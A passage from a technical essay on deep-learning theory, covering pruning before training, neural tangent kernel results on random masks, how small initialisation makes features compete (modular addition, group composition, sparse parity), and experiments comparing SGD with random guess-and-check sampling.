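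They compared GraSP with several other methods on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-32 that reaches 74.6% accuracy unpruned. Optimal brain damage, a method from 1990, prunes a trained network by estimating each weight's effect on the loss.

| Method | Mask chosen | 10% of weights left | 5% left | 2% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal brain damage | after training | 72.0% | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| Lottery ticket, rewound to the fifth pass | after training | 71.4% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
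| Lottery ticket, rewound to initialisation | after training | 69.0% | 65.0% | 57.4% |
| GraSP | before training | 69.2% | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | before training | 68.9% | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| Random pruning | before training | not given | 64.7% | 50.9% |

GraSP slightly beat tickets rewound to initialisation, but did not beat the methods that made fuller use of a trained network. Its advantage over random pruning was small with 5% of the weights left and large with 2%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights reached 68.1% accuracy with GraSP and 62.0% with SNIP, compared with 75.7% for the full network.

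### Copying the dense network's kernel

GraSP needs labelled examples to compute the loss. Liu and Zenke (2020), in *Finding trainable sparse networks through Neural Tangent Transfer*, avoided labels by asking for a sparse network that would learn in the same way as the dense one. In the linearised network, the outputs on the training inputs at every moment depend only on the initial outputs, the kernel and the targets. Two networks with the same initial outputs and the same kernel will therefore follow the same path on those inputs, whatever the targets turn out to be. Neural Tangent Transfer looks for a mask m and starting weights θ̃ that minimise

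J = (1/n) ‖f(m ⊙ θ̃) − f(θ₀)‖² + (γ²/n²) ‖K(m ⊙ θ̃) − K(θ₀)‖²

The first term compares the two networks' initial outputs on n unlabelled inputs, and the second compares their kernels entry by entry. γ sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins by removing the smallest weights of a random dense network, then adjusts the remaining weights by gradient descent on J, updating the mask from time to time to keep the largest weights.

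Liu and Zenke tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. When every layer had to keep the same share of its weights, the method did much better than its rivals, especially after heavy pruning:

| Weights left in each layer | Random pruning | SNIP | Neural Tangent Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.9% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| 3% | 58.1% | 55.6% | 65.6% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 27.8% | 52.1% |

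The differences almost disappeared when the methods could divide the weights freely among layers. With 1% of all weights left, Neural Tangent Transfer reached 68.8% and SNIP 67.1%. The number of weights kept in each layer therefore mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

Before training begins, the method selects which weights to keep and also changes their values. The networks it was compared with kept their random values, or rescaled versions of them, so these comparisons can't separate the benefit of the mask from that of the adjusted weights.

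Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, adapted the method to adversarial training, in which a network learns from images deliberately altered to fool it. Their kernel pairs the slopes on the original images with the slopes on the altered ones. The search adjusts weights but returns only the mask, and the subnetwork then trains from its original random weights. They prove a bound on the gap between the sparse and dense networks' outputs, and report that the trained subnetworks performed about as well as dense ones. These subnetworks are closer to winning tickets in the 2018 sense, and the search finds them without training the full network first.

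### How these masks compare with pruning after training

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2024), in *Finding Lottery Tickets in Vision Models via Data-driven Spectral Foresight Pruning*, compared the later generation of methods. Their own, Path eXclusion, tries to preserve the kernel's trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and also the sum of all squared slopes over the training examples. It works with an upper bound on the trace:

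trace of K ≤ ‖A‖² × ‖B‖²

A describes how the outputs depend on each path through the network, given the training inputs, and B describes how each path's strength depends on the weights along it. A weight's score is its share of this bound. The method removes the lowest-scoring weights over many small rounds, without training between rounds.

Their ImageNet results for ResNet-50 show how little separates the better methods, and how well random pruning does:

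| Method | 10.7% of weights left | 4.4% left |
|---|---|---|
| Path eXclusion | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| GraSP | 67.2% | 60.0% |
| Random pruning | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| Smallest initial weights removed | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| SNIP | 60.5% | 45.8% |

Path eXclusion and iterative magnitude pruning both reached 77.4% accuracy with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 when only 1.8% of the weights were left. Path eXclusion found its mask in 28 seconds, compared with 3.8 hours for iterative magnitude pruning. GraSP reached 76.3%, and removing the smallest initial weights gave 76.1%.

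This is an impressive saving, but it doesn't show that the kernel can find winning tickets. A full ResNet-20 classifies about 92% of these images correctly, so none of the methods produced a subnetwork that matched it at this level of pruning. At milder levels, where matching is possible, pruning after training has generally done better. *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks* (Yang and Wang, 2022) summarises earlier work as finding that masks chosen before training perform worse than iterative magnitude pruning, while random masks are surprisingly competitive.

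Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, offer a reason for the shortfall. With a more stable training method, they could rewind large networks to initialisation and still find tickets. But those tickets trained back to the same regions of weight space as before, so Maene and colleagues concluded that finding them requires training the dense network first. A kernel computed at initialisation does not contain information from that training, though it might still lead to other good subnetworks.

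### Random masks in very wide networks

For random masks, the kernel regime gives an exact result. Yang and Wang considered a ReLU network with L hidden layers. They left the weights on the inputs alone and kept every other weight with probability α. As the layers become infinitely wide, the pruned network's kernel approaches

K_pruned = αᴸ × K_full

Each neuron adds up signals from very many others, so removing a random share of them shrinks the total without changing its pattern. With three hidden layers and a fifth of the weights kept (α = 0.2), the kernel shrinks by a factor of 0.2³ = 0.008, and training at the same step size would be 125 times slower. The factor cancels in the trained function because the kernel enters the prediction once directly and once as an inverse. Dividing the surviving weights by √α removes the factor from the kernel itself.

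So at infinite width, a random mask does not reduce accuracy. To keep a finite network's kernel within a small fixed distance of its limit, the bound requires a width that grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of weights kept. A network that keeps 10% of its weights must be ten times as wide as a dense one, so each inner layer has 100 times as many weights before pruning and ten times as many after. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any saving over a narrower dense network.

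In experiments with ordinary training, wider networks also lost less accuracy to random pruning. A widened ResNet-20 with 86.6% of its weights removed at random came within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The proof needs a mask that is independent of the weights, which rules out SNIP, GraSP and magnitude pruning. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025), in *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, propose a way to include them. They treat a mask as a graph linking the neurons of neighbouring layers, and conjecture that as the width grows, each method's masks approach a fixed graphon, a function W(u, v) that gives the probability of a connection between a neuron at position u in one layer and a neuron at position v in the next. Random pruning gives a constant W. In networks of up to 2,000 neurons per layer, the masks from SNIP, GraSP and a third method each settled into a different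 pattern.

Pham and colleagues derived a kernel from each pattern and found that its eigenvalues correlate with how quickly the pruned networks train. If the conjecture holds, the important factor in very wide networks is how densely a method connects different groups of neurons, and it hardly matters which individual weights started with good values.

### Winning tickets when the weights barely move

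In Yang and Wang's limit, nearly every random subnetwork trains to the same function as the full network, apart from the effect of the random initial outputs. With rescaled weights, these subnetworks meet Frankle and Carbin's definition of a winning ticket. But they would do just as well with new random weights, because the kernel is the same for every random initialization. The 2018 control experiment, which showed the value of the original weights, would therefore give the same result for the original and new weights.

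Iterative magnitude pruning would also be pointless in the kernel regime, because weights hardly move there. The smallest weights after training are almost exactly the smallest weights before it, so the mask would contain almost no information about the data. In the actual experiments, the weights in winning tickets had moved further than the other weights, so those tickets evidently depend on larger movements than the kernel regime allows.

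Pruning can still select a subnetwork if it acts on the changes in the weights, without their random starting values. *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (Elesedy, 2020) analyses iterative magnitude pruning in linear models trained by gradient flow, partly to explain why a weight's size is a useful guide to whether to prune it. The three-weight model fits this setting if its weights start at zero. Training gives weights of 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3. Removing either of the two smaller weights and retraining gives 1 for the first weight and 0 for the other remaining weight, which a second round of pruning can remove. Pruning therefore reaches the one-weight solution that gradient flow alone does not find, and the prediction for the new input rises from 0.33 to 1.

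Yang and Wang expect any benefit of pruning for accuracy on new data to appear only when networks learn features, a case their kernel analysis excludes.

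## When features compete and the starting weights decide the winner

In the kernel regime, a strong feature contributes more than a weak one but never displaces it. For one feature to displace another, features must grow faster the larger they already are. Features can grow this way in networks with small starting weights, because each layer multiplies the signal by another weight.

### Growth in proportion to size

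Suppose a model combines several candidate features, and candidate i has strength wᵢ. Write the strength as a square, wᵢ = vᵢ², and let gradient flow train vᵢ. The square stands in for a path through two layers, whose effect is a product of two weights. By the chain rule,

dvᵢ/dt = −∂L/∂vᵢ = −2vᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ

Since dwᵢ/dt = 2vᵢ dvᵢ/dt, the strength itself changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = −4wᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ

So a candidate grows in proportion to its present size. It also grows in proportion to its usefulness, uᵢ = −∂L/∂wᵢ, which is how fast the loss falls as the candidate gets stronger. While all the strengths are tiny, the output hardly changes, so the usefulness stays almost constant and

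wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0) exp(4uᵢt)

Suppose two candidates with usefulness 0.6 and 0.5 both start at 10⁻⁶. When the first has grown by a factor of 10⁶ to reach 1, the second has grown by a factor of only 10⁵ to reach 0.1, because its exponent is five-sixths as large. If both start at 10⁻¹², the second is at 0.01 when the first reaches 1. If gradient flow instead trains the strengths directly from zero, each grows at a constant rate, and the second stays at five-sixths of the first.

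These formulas describe only the early phase, but we can use a small model to see how training ends. Let the output be 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₂, the target 1, and the loss half the squared error. The first candidate's usefulness is then 0.6 times the remaining error, and the second's is 0.5 times, so the second is less useful throughout training. The table gives how much each candidate's strength has grown by the end of training and its share of the change in output.

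| What gradient flow trains | Starting strength | Growth in w₁ | Growth in w₂ | Shares of the change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.55 | 0.14 | 93% and 7% |
| v₁ and v₂ | 10⁻¹² | 1.65 | 0.015 | 99.2% and 0.8% |
| v₁ and v₂ | 100 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 59% and 41% |
| w₁ and w₂ | 0 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 59% and 41% |

In the third row, the large initial output is subtracted, so the model again starts at zero. Its strengths change by only about 1%, so their growth rates stay almost constant, as in the kernel regime. Multiplicative growth therefore produces selection only when the starting weights are small.

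For one candidate to exclude the other, both must also reduce the same error. If they accounted for separate parts of the target, the second would be just as useful after the network learned the first, and the network would learn it about 20% later. Multiplicative growth can therefore determine the order in which a network learns features without preventing it from learning any of them.

### How much a head start counts

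In this model, a candidate's starting size matters less than its usefulness. If two candidates are equally useful and one starts twice as large as the other, it stays twice as large throughout the early phase. Making both starting values smaller doesn't increase that advantage, but it greatly increases the advantage of being more useful.

The balance changes when a feature's strength is the product of three weights. Let all three have the same size, a. The slope for each weight contains the product of the other two, so da/dt = ua², which gives

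1/a(t) = 1/a(0) − ut

The size grows rapidly as t approaches 1/(u × a(0)), so doubling the starting size halves this time. With only two weights, da/dt = ua, and the time to reach size 1 is log(1/a(0))/u, which hardly changes when a tiny starting size is doubled.

Suppose candidate A has usefulness 0.6 and candidate B has usefulness 0.5 but starts twice as large. The table shows when each reaches size 1 under the early equations.

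| Weights multiplied together | Starting size of A | Time for A | Time for B | Arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 23.0 | 26.2 | A |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 46.1 | 53.9 | A |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.67 million | 1.00 million | B |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 1.67 trillion | 1.00 trillion | B |

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) draw the same contrast for a broad class of models in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*. When a model multiplies two sets of weights, the sizes of the target's components usually determine the order of learning. With three or more sets, the random starting values still affect the order, however small they are. The starting weights can therefore determine which candidate wins even when all candidates are equally useful.

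### One frequency in each neuron

The most detailed example is modular addition, the clock-style arithmetic described earlier. He et al. trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from a 23-number clock. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and uses the same weights for both inputs. It also has 23 output weights, one for each possible answer.

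Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each whole number of cycles around the clock from 1 to 11. Each wave has a size and a phase, an angle that gives the position of its peak. A neuron's random starting weights contain all 11 frequencies. After training, its input weights and output weights each follow a single wave almost perfectly, and the two waves have the same frequency. Together, the trained neurons cover all 11 frequencies.

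The phases matter because the two layers have to work together. For their theory, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, squaring its response to the inputs x and y produces the term

2 cos(ωx + φ) cos(ωy + φ) = cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(ω(x − y))

where ω is 2π/23 times the number of cycles. The first part on the right depends on the sum of the inputs, which is what the network has to compute. An output wave with phase 2φ turns it into a score that peaks at the correct answer. The misalignment D is the angular distance between the output wave's actual phase and 2φ, which ranges from 0° to 180°.

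Let α be the size of the input wave, β the size of the output wave, and p the number of positions on the clock. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron follows its own three equations:

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The first two equations describe multiplicative growth with three factors, because squaring makes the input wave count twice. Cos D corresponds to usefulness, but it changes during training. Misalignment always falls, and it falls faster as the waves grow. A frequency that starts more than 90° out of alignment shrinks until its misalignment drops below 90°, then grows.

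Alignment improves much faster than the waves grow. If both waves start at the same size, the product sin D × β × α² stays constant, and sin D falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time the output wave has doubled. A misalignment that started at 60° has then dropped to about 3.5°.

Small differences in starting angle still have a large effect. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start at size 0.001, one misaligned by 30° and the other by 60°. Under the approximate equations, when the first frequency's output wave reaches size 1, the second's has reached only about 0.012. The approximation becomes inaccurate before then, but by the time it does, the first frequency already has a large lead.

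He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same small size κ with random phases, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron, in time at most of order log(p)/(pκ). The proof assumes a squaring activation instead of ReLU, gradient flow, and training on every pair of inputs. Equal starting sizes are also a simplification, since they leave only misalignment to determine which frequency dominates.

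In a neuron with fully random starting weights, where the sizes varied too, the winning frequency began with a relatively large wave and a small misalignment. The researchers also tried many combinations of starting size and misalignment and measured the wave's size after 10,000 steps. Larger starting waves and smaller misalignments both gave larger final waves. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in ordinary runs, because the researchers set the starting conditions themselves.

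Alignment might also help explain why the strongest initial circles didn't always survive in Ding and colleagues' experiments. A strong feature with poorly aligned layers could lose to a weaker one with better alignment. However, Ding and colleagues' networks were built differently, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

Squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU in this task. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with squaring or the absolute value, without retraining, the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³ instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. The solution therefore relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does.

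The match isn't exact because the frequencies aren't fully independent. A ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency also develops small waves at multiples of that frequency. These waves are weaker at higher multiples, and the main frequency still dominates.

### Other operations than clock addition

The same kind of competition occurs in a much larger family of tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every combination can be undone. The numbers on a clock form a group under addition. The six rotations and reflections that leave an equilateral triangle looking the same also form a group, although the order in which you combine two of them can change the result.

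Mathematicians can describe any finite group with building blocks called irreducible representations. For a clock, these are the waves. The triangle has three, two of which assign a single number to each operation, while the third assigns a two-by-two matrix.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that learns to combine any two elements of a finite group. The theory again uses squaring neurons and the complete set of input pairs. Gradient flow first trains only the directions of each neuron's weight lists and keeps their lengths fixed. With probability one over the random initialisation, all of a neuron's components fade to zero except those for one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate.

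For groups whose elements can be combined in either order, He and colleagues also find that the representation dominant at initialisation almost surely wins, while the others shrink exponentially relative to it. Every representation except the trivial one, which treats all elements alike, is equally likely to win in a given neuron, so the task determines only which representations compete.

When the representation consists of matrices, training also changes the internal structure of the winning representation, which the starting weights contain only in a rough form. The neuron's weights in that representation form matrices that typically have full rank at initialisation. Gradient flow reduces each matrix to rank one, so that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and aligns the matrices of the two layers.

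### Matching neurons to parts of the target

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied how different neurons divide up a task, which competition inside a single neuron doesn't explain. They used alternating gradient flows, a simplified account of training from small weights. As Yarotsky and colleagues describe it, inactive neurons first compete for useful directions. When one becomes active, the loss falls in a faster phase, and then the remaining neurons compete again.

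This produces a loss curve shaped like a staircase. The account predicts the timing and size of the drops in several types of network. Kunin and colleagues proved that it matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks, a simple type, as the starting weights approach zero. It is an approximation for more general networks.

Yarotsky and colleagues prove an exact result for models that add up many units, each the product of at least three weight vectors. The target is also a sum of such products, called components, which are at right angles to one another, so learning one doesn't disturb the rest. For each unit and component, the starting weights determine a clock, the time at which the unit would learn the component if nothing else interfered. In the three-weight example above, the clock was 1/(u × a(0)).

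As the starting weights approach zero, training follows a simple procedure known as greedy matching. It goes through the clocks from earliest to latest. If the unit and the component are both still free, the unit learns the component. Otherwise nothing happens. Suppose three units and two components have these clocks:

| Unit | Clock for component 1 | Clock for component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
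| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 7 |

Unit A learns component 1 at time 2. It would have learned component 2 at time 3, but it has already committed to component 1, so unit B learns component 2 at time 4. Unit C learns nothing. The starting weights determine all of this, but the timing of any one unit isn't enough to predict what it learns, because that also depends on what the other units have already learned.

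If there are at least as many units as components, the model eventually learns the whole target. With fewer units, it misses some components, and not necessarily the weakest, because favorable starting weights can lead it to learn a weaker component instead of a stronger one. When all the components are equally strong, the model learns them in a completely random order.

The overall loss curve is nevertheless predictable in large models. Let s be the average number of clocks per unit that have run out. With equally strong components and as many units as components, the share of components not yet learned is close to 1/(1 + s), which is 50% when s is 1. With twice as many units, it is about 23% at the same moment, because each component has more chances of an early match.

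The theorem covers modular addition if the weights are complex numbers, because each wave is then a separate component of the target. It requires gradient flow with a squared loss on all input pairs, and units that multiply their inputs instead of passing a sum through ReLU. It doesn't establish how small the starting weights of a large model must be for the prediction to hold.

### Width as extra draws

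Sparse parity is a harder test of whether a network's success depends only on lucky starting weights. Each example has n inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The learner isn't told which k. With 50 inputs and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a rule based on only two of the three relevant inputs is right exactly half the time. Since a partly correct set does no better than chance, it might seem that a network can find the right one only by luck.

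But the gradient still differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs, even when neither relevant input predicts the answer alone. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs, two of them relevant, and its input and output weights are all 1. It is active when most of its inputs are +1. Suppose also that the loss falls when the output agrees in sign with the answer. Averaged over all 32 input combinations, a gradient step raises each relevant weight by about 0.19 times the step size and lowers each irrelevant weight by about 0.06 times the step size.

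Whether this helps depends on the random signs of the starting weights. If the two relevant weights start with opposite signs, then by the same calculation the relevant weights shrink and the irrelevant ones grow. A neuron with random signs therefore has an even chance of a good start in this example, and the chance that ten independent neurons all start badly is less than 0.1%.

With more inputs, the difference between relevant and irrelevant weights becomes small compared with the noise from individual examples, so learning takes many steps. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) found that networks trained on sparse parity stay at chance for a long time and then improve abruptly. It showed that SGD gradually amplifies the relevant weights throughout the flat period, rather than searching blindly until it finds the answer, which would produce a similar curve. This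 progress is not visible in the loss or the accuracy.

In random sampling, each guess is independent, so the thousandth is no more likely to succeed than the first. But a neuron trained by gradient descent for a thousand steps may be much closer to the solution than it was at the start, even if its accuracy hasn't improved.

Width can act like a parallel search over starting weights. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) showed that wider networks can learn sparse parities from fewer examples, because they are more likely to contain "lottery ticket" neurons, whose favourable starting weights let them find the relevant inputs with less data. Sparse initialisation, which connects each neuron to only a few inputs at the start, also helped.

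A simple calculation shows why the two work well together. Suppose each neuron starts with connections to ten of the 50 inputs, chosen at random. The chance that these include all three relevant inputs is about 0.6%. The chance that a network contains at least one such neuron is 46% with 100 neurons and 99.8% with 1,000. Such a neuron still has seven irrelevant connections, which the network must learn to ignore during training.

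### Winning tickets in terms of features

In the examples so far, the winners were frequencies and neurons, whereas the original pruning experiments selected individual weights. Bebchuk and Shavit connected the two kinds of selection in networks whose internal features they could read directly. Their networks learn logical rules made of several clauses. A clause is true when all four of its inputs are on, and the rule is true when at least one clause is true.

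The codes in these networks are patterns of signs. A neuron that pushes the output toward yes typically has four positive values for a clause's inputs, while one that pushes it toward no has one positive and three negative. A neuron's distance from a code for a given clause is the number of these four signs that are wrong, and a near-code has at most one wrong sign.

The table gives the full results of the example run mentioned earlier, in which the mask kept the 25% of first-layer weights that were largest after training.

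| First-layer weights kept | Values of those weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | after training | 97.8% |
| 25% | after training | 72.5% |
| 25% | at initialisation | 85.6% |
| 25% | retrained from initialisation | 96.3% |

The mask worked better on the initial weights than on the trained weights that had produced it. Each code in this network depends on a whole row of weights, so deleting three-quarters of the weights changes every pattern in that row. This destroyed codes in the trained network but created codes in the untrained one. Some features present after rewinding were therefore absent from the full network at initialisation.

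A larger set of experiments compared masks taken from trained networks with random masks, both keeping half of the first-layer weights. Near-codes were equally common under both kinds of mask, at 37% of all places where a code could form. But under the masks from trained networks, near-codes were more often in the places where codes later formed. Of the places that held a code after retraining, 69% had a near-code at the start, compared with 55% for random masks.

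Accuracy followed the same order. The rewound tickets reached 76.7%, close to the full network's 77.1%, while networks with random masks reached 73.6%. A narrower, unpruned network with the same number of first-layer weights as the pruned networks reached 70.7%. Spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons therefore helped even with a random mask, probably because codes had more places to form.

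Whether a near-code survives training depends on the other codes in its neuron as well as on its own starting weights. When one neuron carries many codes, they interfere with each other. Some near-codes disappeared, particularly in neurons that had near-codes for many other clauses, and some final codes formed in places that hadn't looked promising. In the example run, one code changed neurons because its old neuron would otherwise have carried four codes.

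Retraining the same initial weights can also lead to a different solution. In the larger experiments, the rewound tickets recovered only about 53% of the full network's codes in the same neurons, compared with 20% for random masks, so the tickets preserve part of the original solution. When a code did not reappear in its old neuron, the network often formed a matching code elsewhere.

Bebchuk and Shavit then used this picture to choose masks. They ranked places by how close they were to a code and how quickly they were approaching one, and kept the weights that supported the highest-ranked places. This usually recovered more exact codes than SNIP, GraSP or keeping the largest weights at the same point in training. It was only slightly more accurate than keeping the largest weights. They studied small networks on logical tasks, and don't claim that the same codes exist in larger models.

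### Winners that work only in combination

Selecting a good feature doesn't amount to selecting a good network. In modular addition, a neuron with a perfectly aligned frequency still can't add. Its score for each possible answer j is proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets points to the correct answer. The second is noise twice as large, and the factor in front of the brackets reduces the neuron's response to some pairs of inputs to almost zero.

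The noise depends on the neuron's phase, so it cancels when many neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread. If all frequencies are equally common as well, He and colleagues show that the total score for each answer is proportional to the following sum, which starts at −1:

- add p/2 if the answer is x + y
- add p/4 if the answer is 2x
- add p/4 if the answer is 2y

For two different inputs on a clock with 23 positions, the correct answer scores 10.5, the two false peaks score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1. The false peaks never disappear, but the network gives the right answer because the correct peak is higher.

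The required variety comes from the separate competition in each neuron. In the theory, each of the 11 frequencies is equally likely to win, so a network with 512 neurons has about 47 for each frequency and practically no chance of missing one. A network with 20 neurons would miss 1.6 frequencies on average. The network needs enough neurons to cover all the frequencies and phases, but no single neuron has to be exceptionally lucky.

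He and colleagues measured how much this variety contributes by building networks of 128 neurons, all at the same scale. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. When the networks had every frequency but their phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from assigning equal probability to all 23 answers.

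Strong selection within each neuron gives it a clean feature, but similar selection among the neurons would damage the solution by leaving only a handful in control. In practice, networks trained with squaring neurons often become unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. ReLU networks avoid this, and their neurons end up at similar sizes.

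The winners can also keep changing after they emerge. In Yarotsky and colleagues' model, representing each frequency exactly takes three units if the weights are real instead of complex. In a simulation with a five-number clock, the units joined one after another, and the earlier ones kept adjusting as later ones joined. For each of the two frequencies, the loss fell in three stages, by 10%, 20% and 10% of its original value, and the stages of the two frequencies overlapped. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this happens generally, but have not proved it.

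They also cite research in which changing the initialisation and training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different methods of modular addition. A forecast based on starting frequencies therefore applies only to networks that use the method studied here.

The frequencies separate while the weights are still so small that the network gives every answer almost the same probability. Each neuron's gradient depends on its own weights in the two layers. The network starts to work only when many of the features learned by individual neurons have grown large enough to be added together, so complete solutions never compete with each other.

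## Replacing gradient descent with random draws

Guess and check does select among complete networks, since it draws each one at random and accepts it only if it fits the training data. The strongest version of the selection claim is that the first network accepted will do about as well on new data as one trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent would then just be a faster way to find what random sampling would eventually find, and good generalisation would come from the architecture and the initialisation.

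Whether gradient descent and random sampling would produce similar networks is a separate question from whether the sampling is feasible, and evidence about one is of little use in answering the other.

### From random weights to random functions

Many weight settings compute the same function, so drawing weights at random also draws a function at random, and some functions come up far more often than others. Write P(f) for the probability that a random network computes the function f. In Bayesian terms this is the prior. The posterior is the probability that guess and check returns f, given the training set S:

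P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the probability that a single random network fits S, which is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit.

Suppose only two functions fit the training data, and a random network computes the first with probability 1 in 1,000 and the second with probability 1 in 100,000. Drawing random networks until one fits the data returns the first function 99% of the time and takes about 990 draws on average. If both functions were a billion times rarer, the search would still return the first 99% of the time, but it would take about 990 billion draws. How often the search returns each function depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, while the expected number of draws depends on their sum.

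### A million training runs

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared this posterior with the functions that SGD finds. Wentworth relied on these experiments when he wrote that SGD effectively picks a random function that fits the training data.

The networks' main task was to tell even from odd MNIST digits after training on 10,000 images. To make functions countable, the researchers treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images. That still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

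To estimate how likely SGD is to produce each set of test answers, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons a million times, each time from new random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors and counted how often each set of answers came up. They couldn't estimate the posterior by counting in the same way, because practically no random network classifies all 10,000 training images correctly. Instead they used the infinite-width limit, where the outputs of random networks are Gaussian and a formula gives the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known. They drew a million sets of answers from that distribution.

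The two samples were very similar. SGD averaged 1.88% error on the test images, and the Gaussian sampler averaged 1.61%. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian draws. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in each sample.

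Only 166,751 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible functions make three errors or fewer, so picking one uniformly at random would almost never find such a function. The number of functions with some property is therefore a poor guide to how often training produces one of them. This also matters for arguments that count the ways an AI system could turn out deceptive.

The correlation also held for other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks trained on clothing images, and for a network that classified film reviews. On a small set of radar readings, the order reversed, with the trained networks averaging 4.59% error and the Gaussian sampler 5.41%.

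The neural tangent kernel matched SGD less well. Functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel's predictions, although the average error was similar, at 1.69%. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the mismatch arose because the kernel theory assumes infinitely small steps, but they had not established the cause.

### What the Gaussian approximation leaves open

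This experiment used a Gaussian formula instead of running guess and check on an actual network. The formula is exact only at infinite width, where the features are fixed in advance, so it can't show what a random network of ordinary width would do once it fits the data. Mingard and colleagues cite a study that sampled finite-width networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD.

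With squared loss, the formula requires outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images, whereas guess and check requires only the right class. For cross-entropy loss, the researchers needed a second approximation, and the agreement was looser.

The agreement may also be less surprising than it looks, because mistakes on different test images were nearly independent. The probability of a whole function is therefore roughly a product of one number per image. If each of the 100 images is about as hard for SGD as for the Gaussian sampler, the two will also give whole functions similar probabilities. SGD finds functions with many errors too rarely for their probabilities to be measured, and Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that the match extends to these functions.

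### Guess and check on sixteen images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on versions of LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and used training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The networks that passed the check were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD, and the researchers proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

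The training sets had to be tiny. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets 16 labels right about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. Real networks don't guess independently on each image, but the number of draws needed still climbs steeply with every example. For ten classes and 100 to 1,000 images, Chiang and colleagues switched to other gradient-free methods, which repeatedly change the current weights and keep the changes that help. Those methods also did well, which shows that training can work without gradients, but because each step builds on the last, the results don't show that independent draws would be enough.

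Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the match between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check barely changed.

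The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies both class scores by that number, and the higher score stays higher. SGD is sensitive to scale because of its loss. If z is the correct class's score minus the other's, the loss on an image is log(1 + exp(−z)), and its slope has size

1 / (1 + exp(z))

The gradient of the logistic loss has size 0.27 when the margin z is 1 but only 0.00005 when z is 10. In a five-layer network without bias terms, making every weight five times larger multiplies z by 3,125. A network with such large weights almost stops learning once it classifies every training image correctly, even if some images are close to the boundary between the classes. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with networks whose training had stalled.

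They had also compared networks at equal loss, after dividing out the size of the weights, and found similar accuracy. Peleg and Hein replied that properly initialised SGD soon reaches losses that random draws almost never do, which leaves few networks to compare. After one pass through the data, SGD's losses were still in the same range as those of guess and check, and at equal loss the SGD networks were already more accurate.

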